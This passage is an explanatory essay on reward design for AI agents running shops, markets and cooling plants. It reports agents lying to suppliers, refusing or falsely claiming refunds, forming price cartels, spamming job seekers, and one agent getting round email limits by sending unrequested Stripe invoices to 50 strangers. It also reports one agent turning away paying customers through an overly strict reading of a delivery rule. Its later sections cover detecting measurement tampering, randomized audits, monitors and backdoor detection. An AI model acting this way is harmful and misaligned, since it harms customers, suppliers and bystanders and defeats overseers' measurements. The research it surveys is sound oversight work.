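Cartea and colleagues also found that their algorithm sometimes does better if another trader accepts its misleading order, because the tilt the order created helps the algorithm resell the shares quickly. Such an order deceives the market just as much, but even a human who placed it would not have intended to cancel it.

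One reply is to judge the intent of the people who deploy the agent. They can run it in a simulated market first and read its trading records afterwards. If a firm saw its agent repeatedly post large orders, sell, and then cancel the orders, and let it continue, the firm would find it hard to call the pattern an accident. This approach keeps the intent requirement but applies it to a decision that a person made. However, it gives firms a reason not to check what their agents do, unless the law requires them to check.

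Byrd therefore suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of detectors for unwanted behaviour. European rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms. A duty to test is easier to enforce than a rule about an algorithm's intentions, because an inspector can check whether the firm ran the tests. But the guided agents' suspiciously high profits suggest that a firm could pass its tests with an agent that manipulates in a way no detector recognises.

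Regulators could also penalise an agent's effect on the market regardless of intent. That would give firms a strong reason to investigate their own agents, though they would face fines for trading that nobody had clearly defined as wrong. The penalty would have little direct effect on the agent's behaviour unless the firm included an estimate of it in the reward.

An instructed language model might leave better evidence of intent than a trained network, because it can write out its reasoning before it trades. A written plan to post orders and cancel them would be strong evidence, but the absence of one would prove little, since models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning.

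Collusion raises a similar legal problem, which also arises with software that sets retail prices. Antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and the algorithms that Dou and colleagues studied showed neither. Courts could perhaps treat the learned punishments as a substitute for an agreement. That wouldn't cover the second mechanism, in which no algorithm punishes another and each has stopped trying a profitable strategy. Requiring algorithms to keep experimenting might restore competition in that case, but in markets with informative prices, the algorithms learned to collude by continuing to experiment.

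## Business profit as reward: harms the accounts leave out

Like a trader who spoofs, an ordinary shop can make money at other people's expense. Its accounts record what the business earns and spends, but leave out most of what customers, suppliers and bystanders lose. An agent rewarded for profit can therefore raise its reward by making them worse off, even when every figure in the accounts is correct.

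### A refused refund

Suppose an agent runs a vending machine, buying drinks for \$2 each and selling them for \$3. A customer gets a spoiled drink and asks for a refund. The table compares refusing the refund with two other ways of raising the balance.

| Action | Gain to the business | Loss to others | How the loss could reach the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a \$3 refund | \$3 | \$3, to the customer | The customer stops buying |
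| Invent a rival quote to get 10 cents off each of 1,000 cans | \$100 | \$100, to the supplier | The supplier finds out |
| Agree with the only other machine nearby to charge \$4 | \$40 a day, shared | About \$100 a day, to customers | A regulator fines the owners |

The first two actions only move money from one party to another, but the price agreement costs customers more than it adds to profit. Raising the price from \$3 to \$4 cuts the two machines' combined sales from 120 drinks a day to 80 and raises their combined profit from \$120 to \$160. The 80 people who still buy pay \$80 more in total. The other 40 go without a drink they valued at between \$3 and \$4, and lose about \$20 altogether.

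Whether refusing the refund pays depends on how long the agent's results count. If the customer used to buy a drink every week and now never comes back, the refusal costs \$1 a week, and after three weeks it has cancelled its own gain. More generally, refusing raises the final balance if

$$F > q\,m\,N$$

where $F$ is the refund, $q$ is the chance that a refusal drives the customer away, $m$ is the weekly profit from that customer, and $N$ is the number of weeks left. If one refused customer in ten leaves, the expected cost is 10 cents a week, so refusing pays whenever fewer than 30 weeks remain. An agent judged on its balance after a year would do best to pay refunds for the first 22 weeks and refuse them from then on. The customer's own \$3 doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation.

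### Simulated shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation with much the same incentives. A language model starts with \$500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, answers complaints and pays a fee of \$2 a day. Andon Labs instructs the model in its prompt that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, but does not train it on that balance.

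Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales. It doesn't mention how the agent treated earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect on sales, $q$ is zero and the most profitable policy is to refuse every refund.

In its review of the year, Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier after falsely claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone.

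The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model could see the true one or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying \$1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying \$1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but failed to get. The rival matched the \$1.00 price.

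Some models also competed in an "arena", where several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. The table gives average balances from the solo runs and describes conduct in both settings. The entries for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also draw on *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, which found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other deceptions.

| Model | Average final balance, solo | Reported conduct |
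|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | \$10,937 | Formed cartels, lied about paying refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
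| Claude Opus 4.6 | \$8,018 | Formed cartels, lied about paying refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | \$7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The most profitable model, Astra, was honest, so a high score doesn't require deception, though Astra might have earned even more by lying. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 isn't good evidence that giving up cartels lowers profit, because a solo run has no rivals to collude with and the difference is smaller than the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5.

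Newer models don't always behave better than older ones. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 lied about a competing quote, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

A human manager with the same instructions would be expected to know that price-fixing is illegal, and few owners want a manager who does it. One could argue that these models did what the prompt asked, and if the owner cares only about the bank balance, an invented quote serves the owner's purpose and isn't metric gaming. But the prompt doesn't force the behaviour, since Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs designs these tests to create temptations without pushing a model towards any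 particular act, according to its slides from the AI Engineer conference (2026). The results therefore show what models will do under temptation, but they're a poor guide to how often it would happen in an ordinary shop.

### Shops with real money

In the first real shops, customers often exploited the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop run by a version of Claude in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. At another machine, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These losses appeared in full in the accounts because they fell on the business itself.

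Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks with a negative profit margin in the second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal problems. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was telling Fortune (2026) that humans probably couldn't do much better, though he has an obvious interest in the claim. An agent that gets better at refusing people who are trying to get a free cube may also refuse people with a fair complaint. Both kinds of refusal raise profit, so profit can't be used to tell them apart.

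Larger businesses have gone less well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that opened in mid-April with a budget of \$21,000. By May it had taken \$5,700 in sales and spent more than \$16,000, including setup costs and 3,000 rubber gloves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent called Luna, at a shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had needed reminding of its own attendance policy. The dismissal may well have been fair given the worker's record, but the accounts would look the same if it had been unfair, because they show the worker's lost wages only as a saving.

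Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) provides the clearest real-money case of harm to outsiders. Each of seven models got \$300, a computer, an email address and a payment account, and was told to make as much money as it could in 72 hours. Together they sent 2,797 emails and had no revenue except \$5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined balance fell from \$2,100 to \$1,740.

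Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a forum thread where people were looking for work and advertised a résumé service to them. One job seeker complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code for problems and ran into the limits on its email accounts. It then noticed that it could get past the limits by sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails every invoice to the recipient. It invoiced 50 strangers a total of \$12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices when complaints came in.

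The agents' balances show the cost of sending the emails but not the harm to recipients. If each email wasted ten seconds, the recipients lost nearly eight hours in total. If anyone had paid an invoice, the accounts would have recorded the payment as a success. The average invoice was for \$247, so two payments of that size would have more than doubled Qwen's starting money.

### Training on what sells

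None of those models learned from its sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model does. They had two small language models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for real products from Amazon. Another model played 20 customers with different personalities, each choosing between two pitches for the same product. The researchers then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons.

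| Model and training | Wins against its untrained self | Pitches that misrepresent the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The paper's headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The sales figure is how far the win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in the number of products sold. In absolute terms, the 14% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales barely improved, so the deception looks more like a side effect of the training than a trade-off for higher sales.

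Still, the researchers ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In the two exceptions, Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to simulated customers.

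In this design, the simulated customers choose a pitch but never receive the product. In Silver and Sutton's terms, they praise the cake without having eaten it. They therefore can't discover a lie, return the product or leave a bad review.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that writes advertisements. Meta first trained a reward model on how real people had responded to past ads, then used its predictions as the reward for AdLlama. In a ten-week trial on Facebook, people clicked on AdLlama's ads at a 6.7% higher rate than on ads from a model that had only imitated good examples. The trial, on a far larger scale than any of the shops, is strong evidence that training on market data works. But a click comes even earlier than a purchase, and a reward based on clicks gives the same credit for an ad that leads someone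 to a useful product as for one that wastes their time.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

The vending agents that fixed prices wrote to one another to do so, but pricing programs can also keep prices high without communicating, much as the simulated trading agents learned to hold back. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2020 result from Calvano and colleagues, who showed that independent Q-learning algorithms could settle on prices above the competitive level. The algorithms started with no knowledge of markets and learned by trial and error.

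Language models can collude without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pricing agents based on language models into simulated markets, where the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. An owner could therefore unknowingly turn a competitive agent into a collusive one by rewriting a sentence. *Institutional AI* also cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms divided up product markets between them without communicating directly.

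In these cases a longer horizon makes the problem worse. In the two-machine example, each owner makes \$80 a day at the shared price of \$4. If one owner charges slightly less, they take nearly all the sales and make about \$160 that day. Suppose the other owner then goes back to \$3 for good, and each makes \$60 a day. Undercutting gains the first owner \$80 once and loses them \$20 every day afterwards. An agent would therefore cut its price if it were judged on one day's profit, but keep it high if it were judged on a year's.

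### When reputation and law bring the costs back

The usual reply is that cheating is bad for business because customers leave, suppliers stop trusting the buyer, and courts award damages, and that an agent that looks far enough ahead will take these consequences into account.

For refunds, this is often right. The customer knows the drink was spoiled, knows which machine sold it, and can buy elsewhere. If customers also warn their friends, each refusal costs the seller more, and honest treatment may be profitable even late in the year. An office shop that serves the same colleagues every week comes close to these conditions. At an airport, most customers would never have come back anyway, so a machine that refuses refunds loses little repeat business, however far ahead its owner plans.

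Reputation is a much weaker check when the injured party doesn't know about the harm. A supplier who matches an invented quote may never learn that it was false. Reputation is also a weak check on a cartel, since customers can only punish two machines that charge the same price by going without a drink. The strangers who received Qwen's invoices weren't customers, so the business had no sales to lose when they objected. Their complaints did stop the experiment, but only because people were reading the agents' mail.

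The law can address some of these harms. El and Zou note that companies may be held responsible for the harm their models do to the public only when a court finds them liable, which leaves out harms that nobody detects or can prove. An agent with \$300 can lose at most \$300. The owner has to pay any larger fine, and so has a good reason to include it in the agent's reward if detection seems likely.

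### Charging the agent for harm

The owner could instead subtract the omitted harms from the reward directly:

$$r = \text{profit} - \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the measured amount of one kind of harm and $w_i$ is the charge for each unit of it. Economists recommend similar charges for pollution. If every $w_i$ equals the real damage per unit, the agent will cause harm only where the benefit to the business exceeds the damage.

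Setting the charges is difficult even for something as simple as an unwanted email. If it wastes ten seconds and people's time is worth \$20 an hour, the damage is about 6 cents. Suppose one email in 1,000 leads to a \$49 sale. Each email then brings in about 5 cents on average, which is less than the charge, so the agent stops sending them. If one in 500 leads to a sale, the average is about 10 cents and the agent keeps sending them. Someone who gets three such emails a day would probably say that 6 cents is far too low, and there is no market price to check it against.

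A charge can also be too high. If every refused refund costs the agent \$10, it will pay every \$3 claim, including the false ones, and anyone can get free drinks by complaining. Wall Street Journal reporters got free products from an agent even without such a charge. The charge should apply only when the agent refuses a valid claim, so somebody has to judge which claims are valid.

The agent can also game the measurement behind the charge. If the program counts refusals, the agent can avoid the charge by promising a refund and never sending it, as some of the Claude models did even without a charge. Counting the money customers receive would fix this. Misleading sales pitches are harder to measure, because the owner needs a detector for them and the agent may learn to evade it, as the apple-gathering agent did. When a harm is hard to measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests weakening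 the reward for profit instead of charging for the harm.

Flat rules avoid the problem of choosing a price for each harm. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three models each started five real businesses with \$1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules banned unsolicited outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

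| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$256 |

Faisal reports nothing like the mass emails and invoices of the Bottleneck Labs experiment. The rules may partly explain this, though the models were also newer. Some dishonesty remained in areas the rules didn't mention. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

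Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing, though a business that had left its \$1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15. Astra read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers even when it could have delivered in time. The accounts also leave out those customers' disappointment.

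## Checking whether a measurement is true

A charge for refused refunds or a reward for saving electricity works only if the count of refusals or the meter reading is accurate. The operator can't compare a reading with the true quantity, only with something else, such as a second instrument, a law of physics or an auditor's own measurement. Each comparison assumes that the agent hasn't also influenced whatever the reading is compared with.

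### Three thermometers

When two thermometers disagree, something is wrong, but it usually takes a third to tell which one to believe. In two-out-of-three voting, a control system acts on what at least two of its three sensors show. For example, it might shut down a chiller only if at least two sensors report a dangerous pressure. For temperature, the equivalent is taking the middle reading. If the thermometers show 7.0, 7.1 and 4.9°C, the middle reading is 7.0°C, whereas the average is 6.3°C.

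The middle reading also limits what an agent can gain by falsifying one instrument. The other two thermometers read 7.0 and 7.1°C, so the middle reading stays in that range whatever the agent does to the third, whereas the agent could shift an average by any amount.

If each thermometer has a probability $p$ of being badly wrong on a given day, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two are wrong is

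$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If $p$ is 1%, a single thermometer gives the operator a false reading about once every 100 days, while the middle reading of three thermometers is false at most about once every nine years.

But sensors often fail for the same reason. A technician might calibrate all three against one faulty reference, or a single database error might corrupt all three records. Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects every thermometer. The vote can then fail about once every 800 days. Adding thermometers would barely help, because the shared cause alone occurs once every 1,000 days.

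An agent can cause the same error in several sensors at once. If all three thermometers sit in the stretch of pipe where the bypass valve sends its trickle of very cold water, all three will show 7°C while the building gets water at 9°C. Spreading the thermometers out and logging them on separate computers gives some of the protection that the single Paris sensor lacked. But thermometers in different places also give different readings when nothing is wrong, so the operator has to tolerate larger differences before raising an alarm.

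Extra instruments also reveal failed attempts at tampering. Roger and colleagues give the example of a diamond in a vault with two cameras. If an AI hacks only one camera, the two pictures won't match. If the diamond is lost through bad luck or poor work, both cameras will more often show that it is gone.

### Balancing the heat

Different kinds of instrument can check one another through physics. The heat that the hypothetical cooling plant removes from its building is

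$$Q = \dot{m}\,c\,(T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the flow of water in kilograms per second and $c$ is 4.19, the kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C. If 80 kg of water a second leaves at 7°C and comes back at 13°C, the plant is removing about 2,010 kW of heat.

That heat has to leave through the cooling towers, along with the heat from the electricity that the chillers use. The water going to the towers gives a separate measurement of the total heat. The table shows what happens when the agent opens the bypass valve and the building's fans work harder to remove the same heat with warmer water. The table leaves out small effects such as heat from the pumps.

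| | Valve shut | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply temperature shown | 7°C | 7°C |
| True supply temperature | 7°C | 9°C |
| Return temperature | 13°C | 15°C |
| Heat removed, calculated from the readings | 2,010 kW | 2,680 kW |
| Electricity used by the chillers | 295 kW | 275 kW |
| Heat released at the towers | 2,305 kW | 2,285 kW |
| Heat unaccounted for | 0 kW | 670 kW |

With the valve open, the plant appears to take in more heat than it releases. That is impossible when the plant is running steadily, so at least one reading must be wrong.

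The same check is much worse at detecting a false electricity reading. If the chillers' meter reads 15% low, the balance is off by about 44 kW. An error of 0.1°C in the temperature difference on the tower side changes the balance by nearly as much, 42 kW, so the operator would probably attribute the gap to ordinary measurement error.

The flow through a main water pipe also has to equal the total flow through its branches. If the main meter shows 80 kg a second and the meters on the three branches show 30, 28 and 12, the branches add up to only 70. The third branch meter may be reading low, but the main meter could also be reading high. Combining several balances can help narrow down which meter is wrong.

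A surprising reading may also be correct, because the plant itself has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) presents an algorithm for telling real changes from measurement errors, using a diagram of which variables affect which. If the supply water really warms up, the return water and the rooms will be affected too, but they won't be if only the thermometer has changed. Engineers could draw much of this diagram for a cooling plant. However, someone who also falsified the return water and room readings could make an instrument fault look like a real change.

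The same weakness affects every consistency check. Let $x$ be the list of heat and electricity flows calculated from the readings, and write the balances as $Ax = 0$, with one row for each balance. If somebody adds a list of false amounts $a$, the balances still hold whenever

$$Aa = 0$$

An agent that can alter more of these flows than there are independent balances can always find such a list, and sometimes altering fewer is enough. In the example, the agent could hide the missing 670 kW from the heat balance by making the warm thermometer on the tower side read 1.6°C too high.

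A new meter adds one more balance that the readings must satisfy, but it may not help if the agent can reach it, because the agent can falsify the new reading too. The utility company's meter at the street, which the agent can't reach, may therefore be more useful than several new meters connected to the plant's own computer.

### Testing the instrument

Voting and balances can both miss an error that all the instruments share. To find it, the operator needs a reference from outside the plant. The US rules for monitors in power-plant chimneys are a well-developed example of this approach.

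The rules first cover where to put the monitor. *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), J. J. Keller Compliance Network's copy of one of the rules, requires a location where the readings are "directly representative of the total emissions from the affected unit". A similar rule for the hypothetical cooling plant would have revealed that the meter left out the fans.

Each day, the monitor measures a gas of known concentration, and the owner compares the reading with the label on the bottle. A linearity check, usually once a quarter, repeats this at low, medium and high concentrations, because an instrument can be right at one level and wrong at another. The owner's written plan also has to explain how each component will be adjusted after a test or repair, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network. Every adjustment changes the readings, so a careless or dishonest one can introduce an error.

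The most demanding test is the relative accuracy test audit, which most monitors undergo once or twice a year. Testers bring their own equipment to the chimney and measure the gas alongside the monitor at least nine times. The result is

$$RA = \frac{|\bar{d}| + |cc|}{\overline{RM}} \times 100\%$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between the monitor and the testers' equipment, $cc$ is an allowance for scatter in those differences, and $\overline{RM}$ is the testers' average reading. If the testers measure 100 parts per million of sulphur dioxide on average, the monitor differs by 4, and the allowance is 2.3, the relative accuracy is 6.3%. The usual limit is 10%, and a monitor that achieves 7.5% or better can wait a year for its next audit instead of half a year. Readings from a monitor that has failed count as missing, so the owner has to replace them with the unfavourable substitutes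 described earlier.

Testing an instrument with bottled gas and comparing it with a second instrument catch different faults. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into their air sampler. The instrument would still pass if someone fed in test gas behind the cotton, but a second sampler in the same air would give a different reading. At a cooling plant, an engineer could do both kinds of check by putting a thermometer in ice water, which is at 0°C, and by comparing it with a trusted portable thermometer in the same pipe.

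An instrument can drift between tests, and an agent that learns every day can begin to exploit the error long before the next test. Frequent tests leave less time for this, and keeping their timing unannounced makes them harder to anticipate.

The testers' equipment and laboratory can also produce errors. A related US procedure for chimney monitors therefore requires testers using certain methods to analyse audit samples from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the same time, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Both the agency and the monitor's operator use the resulting data to judge whether the quality checks are working (EPA, 2016).

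### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with good equipment can still report a false number. In Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, the most polluting factories have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. The going price was about \$480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about \$800 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

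Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a flat \$900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half got \$1,050 per audit, the next quarter \$800 and the last quarter \$700.

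The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious.

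Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The drop probably depended on the regulator acting on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, and it kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

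The new system didn't end false reporting. For particles, 39% of its auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day of the visit.

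The finding about incentives applies readily to companies that sell AI controllers. A vendor that earns a share of the savings shouldn't choose or pay the person who measures them. A language model could do some of the checking more cheaply, but if it comes from the same developer as the agent, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that even rare random audits can deter AI agents if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand when it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

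### Looking for tampering inside a model

An audit may fail if the auditors can't understand what the agent did. In 2023, Roger and colleagues suggested using the information inside a model instead. A model that correctly predicts a reading of 7°C when the bypass valve is open may also represent, somewhere in its network, that the building's water is really at 9°C. The task is to extract that information without knowing the right answers in advance.

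Four datasets were built to test this. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true answer hidden from the detector during training.

| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still there after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and a printed list of the contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really made its profit target | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions |
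| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten version shows three features that the condition should have triggered |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of test cases |

The examples come in two groups, trusted and untrusted. The trusted examples are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted ones are harder and include "fake positives", in which every measurement looks good but the actual outcome is bad. In one fake positive, a program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the code that reports the shine and the contents.

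The researchers scored a detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The simplest approach is to train a model on the trusted examples and hope it learns the truth rather than the measurements, which are identical there. The main alternatives start by training a language model to predict the measurements, including false ones:

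- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, on the theory that these are failed attempts. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, learns to tell them from examples with no tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that the fakes will look stranger than the real successes.
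- *Concept erasure* removes the part of the internal activity that shows whether all the measurements look good. It then trains a probe on what is left, using trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out untrusted successes when training the model's overall verdict, so that it has less chance to learn to count successful tampering as success.

On the diamond puzzles, the evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The evidence probe also did best on the stories and the text properties, but it scored well below a model trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the simple approaches, probably because a program with an innocent bug also passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between its tests is poor evidence of tampering.

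In one variation, each story stated outright whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the evidence probe stopped working. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether tampering had happened. Training the whole model on the same evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring 0.90 to 0.95.

### What later detectors achieved

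*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reuses two of the datasets. Its method trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to predict the truth and the other learns to predict what the measurements show. The method scored within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamond puzzles and did somewhat worse on the stories. Unlike the evidence probe, it doesn't need measurements from the untrusted group, so it could still work against an agent whose tampering never fails.

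In the researchers' own runs, the older evidence probe scored 0.985 on the diamond puzzles and 0.961 on the stories. They report earlier published scores of 0.95 and 0.86, but warn against comparing the two sets directly because the differences may come from training details.

Most other progress has been on related problems. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights. If the model's error on a new input rises and falls with its errors on trusted examples, the model is probably processing that input in the same way as the examples. The method scored 0.98 or higher at detecting several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models trained to disguise their internal activity. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Backdoors are usually planted on purpose,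 and tampering that an agent discovers for itself may look quite different inside the network.

Results from simpler detectors are less encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that they sometimes worked very well, but their performance varied a lot between models, even on simple tasks.

A language model can also act as a monitor by reading the record of what an agent did. METR (2025) reported scores of 0.96 and 0.91 for the best monitors on two kinds of behaviour in real agent runs. Monitoring is better suited to an instructed model that leaves a readable trail of commands than to a network that outputs 12 plant settings every five minutes, because the network leaves much less to read.

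### From puzzles to plants and markets

Roger and colleagues, who had industrial uses in mind, imagine an AI that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters, or that buys and resells electricity instead of generating it. These outcomes are concrete and appear quickly, so an overseer with several good measurements could catch them if the measurements were true. Slow damage to a turbine would be harder to catch, because it might not show up in any measurement for years.

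To use the method at a cooling plant, the operator would first need trusted data. Engineers could collect it by running the plant for some weeks with portable reference instruments attached, and they would also have to vary the settings during that time. The diamond dataset had 25,000 training examples, and a plant that records every five minutes produces that many readings in about 87 days. But neighbouring readings are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than 25,000 separate examples.

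The predictor would also have to represent the water's true temperature, but it might predict well without doing so. The networks in the DeepMind–Trane trials predicted the master thermometer's readings, and they could do that well by learning its errors too. If a network also had to predict the return water temperature, the room temperatures and the readings of the chillers' own thermometers, it would be harder for it to predict well without representing the water's true temperature.

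Detection is also hard because a plant's instruments often disagree without any tampering, just as a program with a bug can pass some tests and fail others. The detector would need examples of actual tampering to tell the difference. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a model to tamper in a safe setting. At a plant, engineers could open the bypass valve or warm a thermometer themselves.

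False alarms would have to become rare. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day at one reading every five minutes, and the staff would soon ignore them. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would reduce false alarms but make brief tampering easier to miss.

None of the 2023 tests included an agent trying to avoid detection. Roger and colleagues suggest that filtering out the most suspicious examples before training the agent might be enough. But the agent would still learn from any trick the detector missed, as the apple-gathering agent did. If an operator uses the detector only to decide when to send an engineer, training does less to teach the agent to fool it, provided the engineer's findings don't go directly into the reward.

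Market data needs a different kind of check. The recorded prices and account balance are usually accurate, but they don't show what prices would have been without the agent's own orders, and no second instrument measures that. An operator could pause the agent's trading at random times and see whether prices tend to fall back after it has been buying. If they do, some of the agent's paper profit came from its own purchases pushing up prices. The test would take many pauses because prices also move for other reasons.

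## Limits on what the agent may do in plants and markets

A check may miss a false reading or reveal it months late, and meanwhile the agent keeps learning from a wrong reward. An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. If a pump has a fixed minimum speed, the agent can't run it any slower, however much reward that would bring. Plants and trading firms had such limits long before they had learning agents, mostly to contain mistakes.

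### Three layers of control

Suppose the agent at the hypothetical cooling plant tries to save electricity by slowing the pumps. Water that moves too slowly through a chiller can freeze and burst the tubes. In a layered design, the agent only proposes a pump speed. A local controller, the ordinary computer that runs the pumps, rejects any proposal below a fixed minimum. A separate safety device measures the flow with its own sensor and switches the chiller off if the flow drops too far.

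The safety device needs its own sensor because the agent and the local controller may share a fault. If the plant's main flow meter reads too high, both act on the false reading, but the safety device still measures the real flow.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in industries such as chemicals and oil refining, covers everything from the sensor to the switch or valve it triggers. The standard grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed, and the lowest grade allows a failure rate between one in 100 and one in ten. A cooling plant would normally rely on simpler cut-outs built into its chillers, which work on the same principle.

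If dangerous situations arise $f$ times a year, the local controller misses a share $p_1$ of them, and the safety device fails in a share $p_2$ of the remaining cases, then

$$\text{damaging events per year} = f\,p_1\,p_2$$

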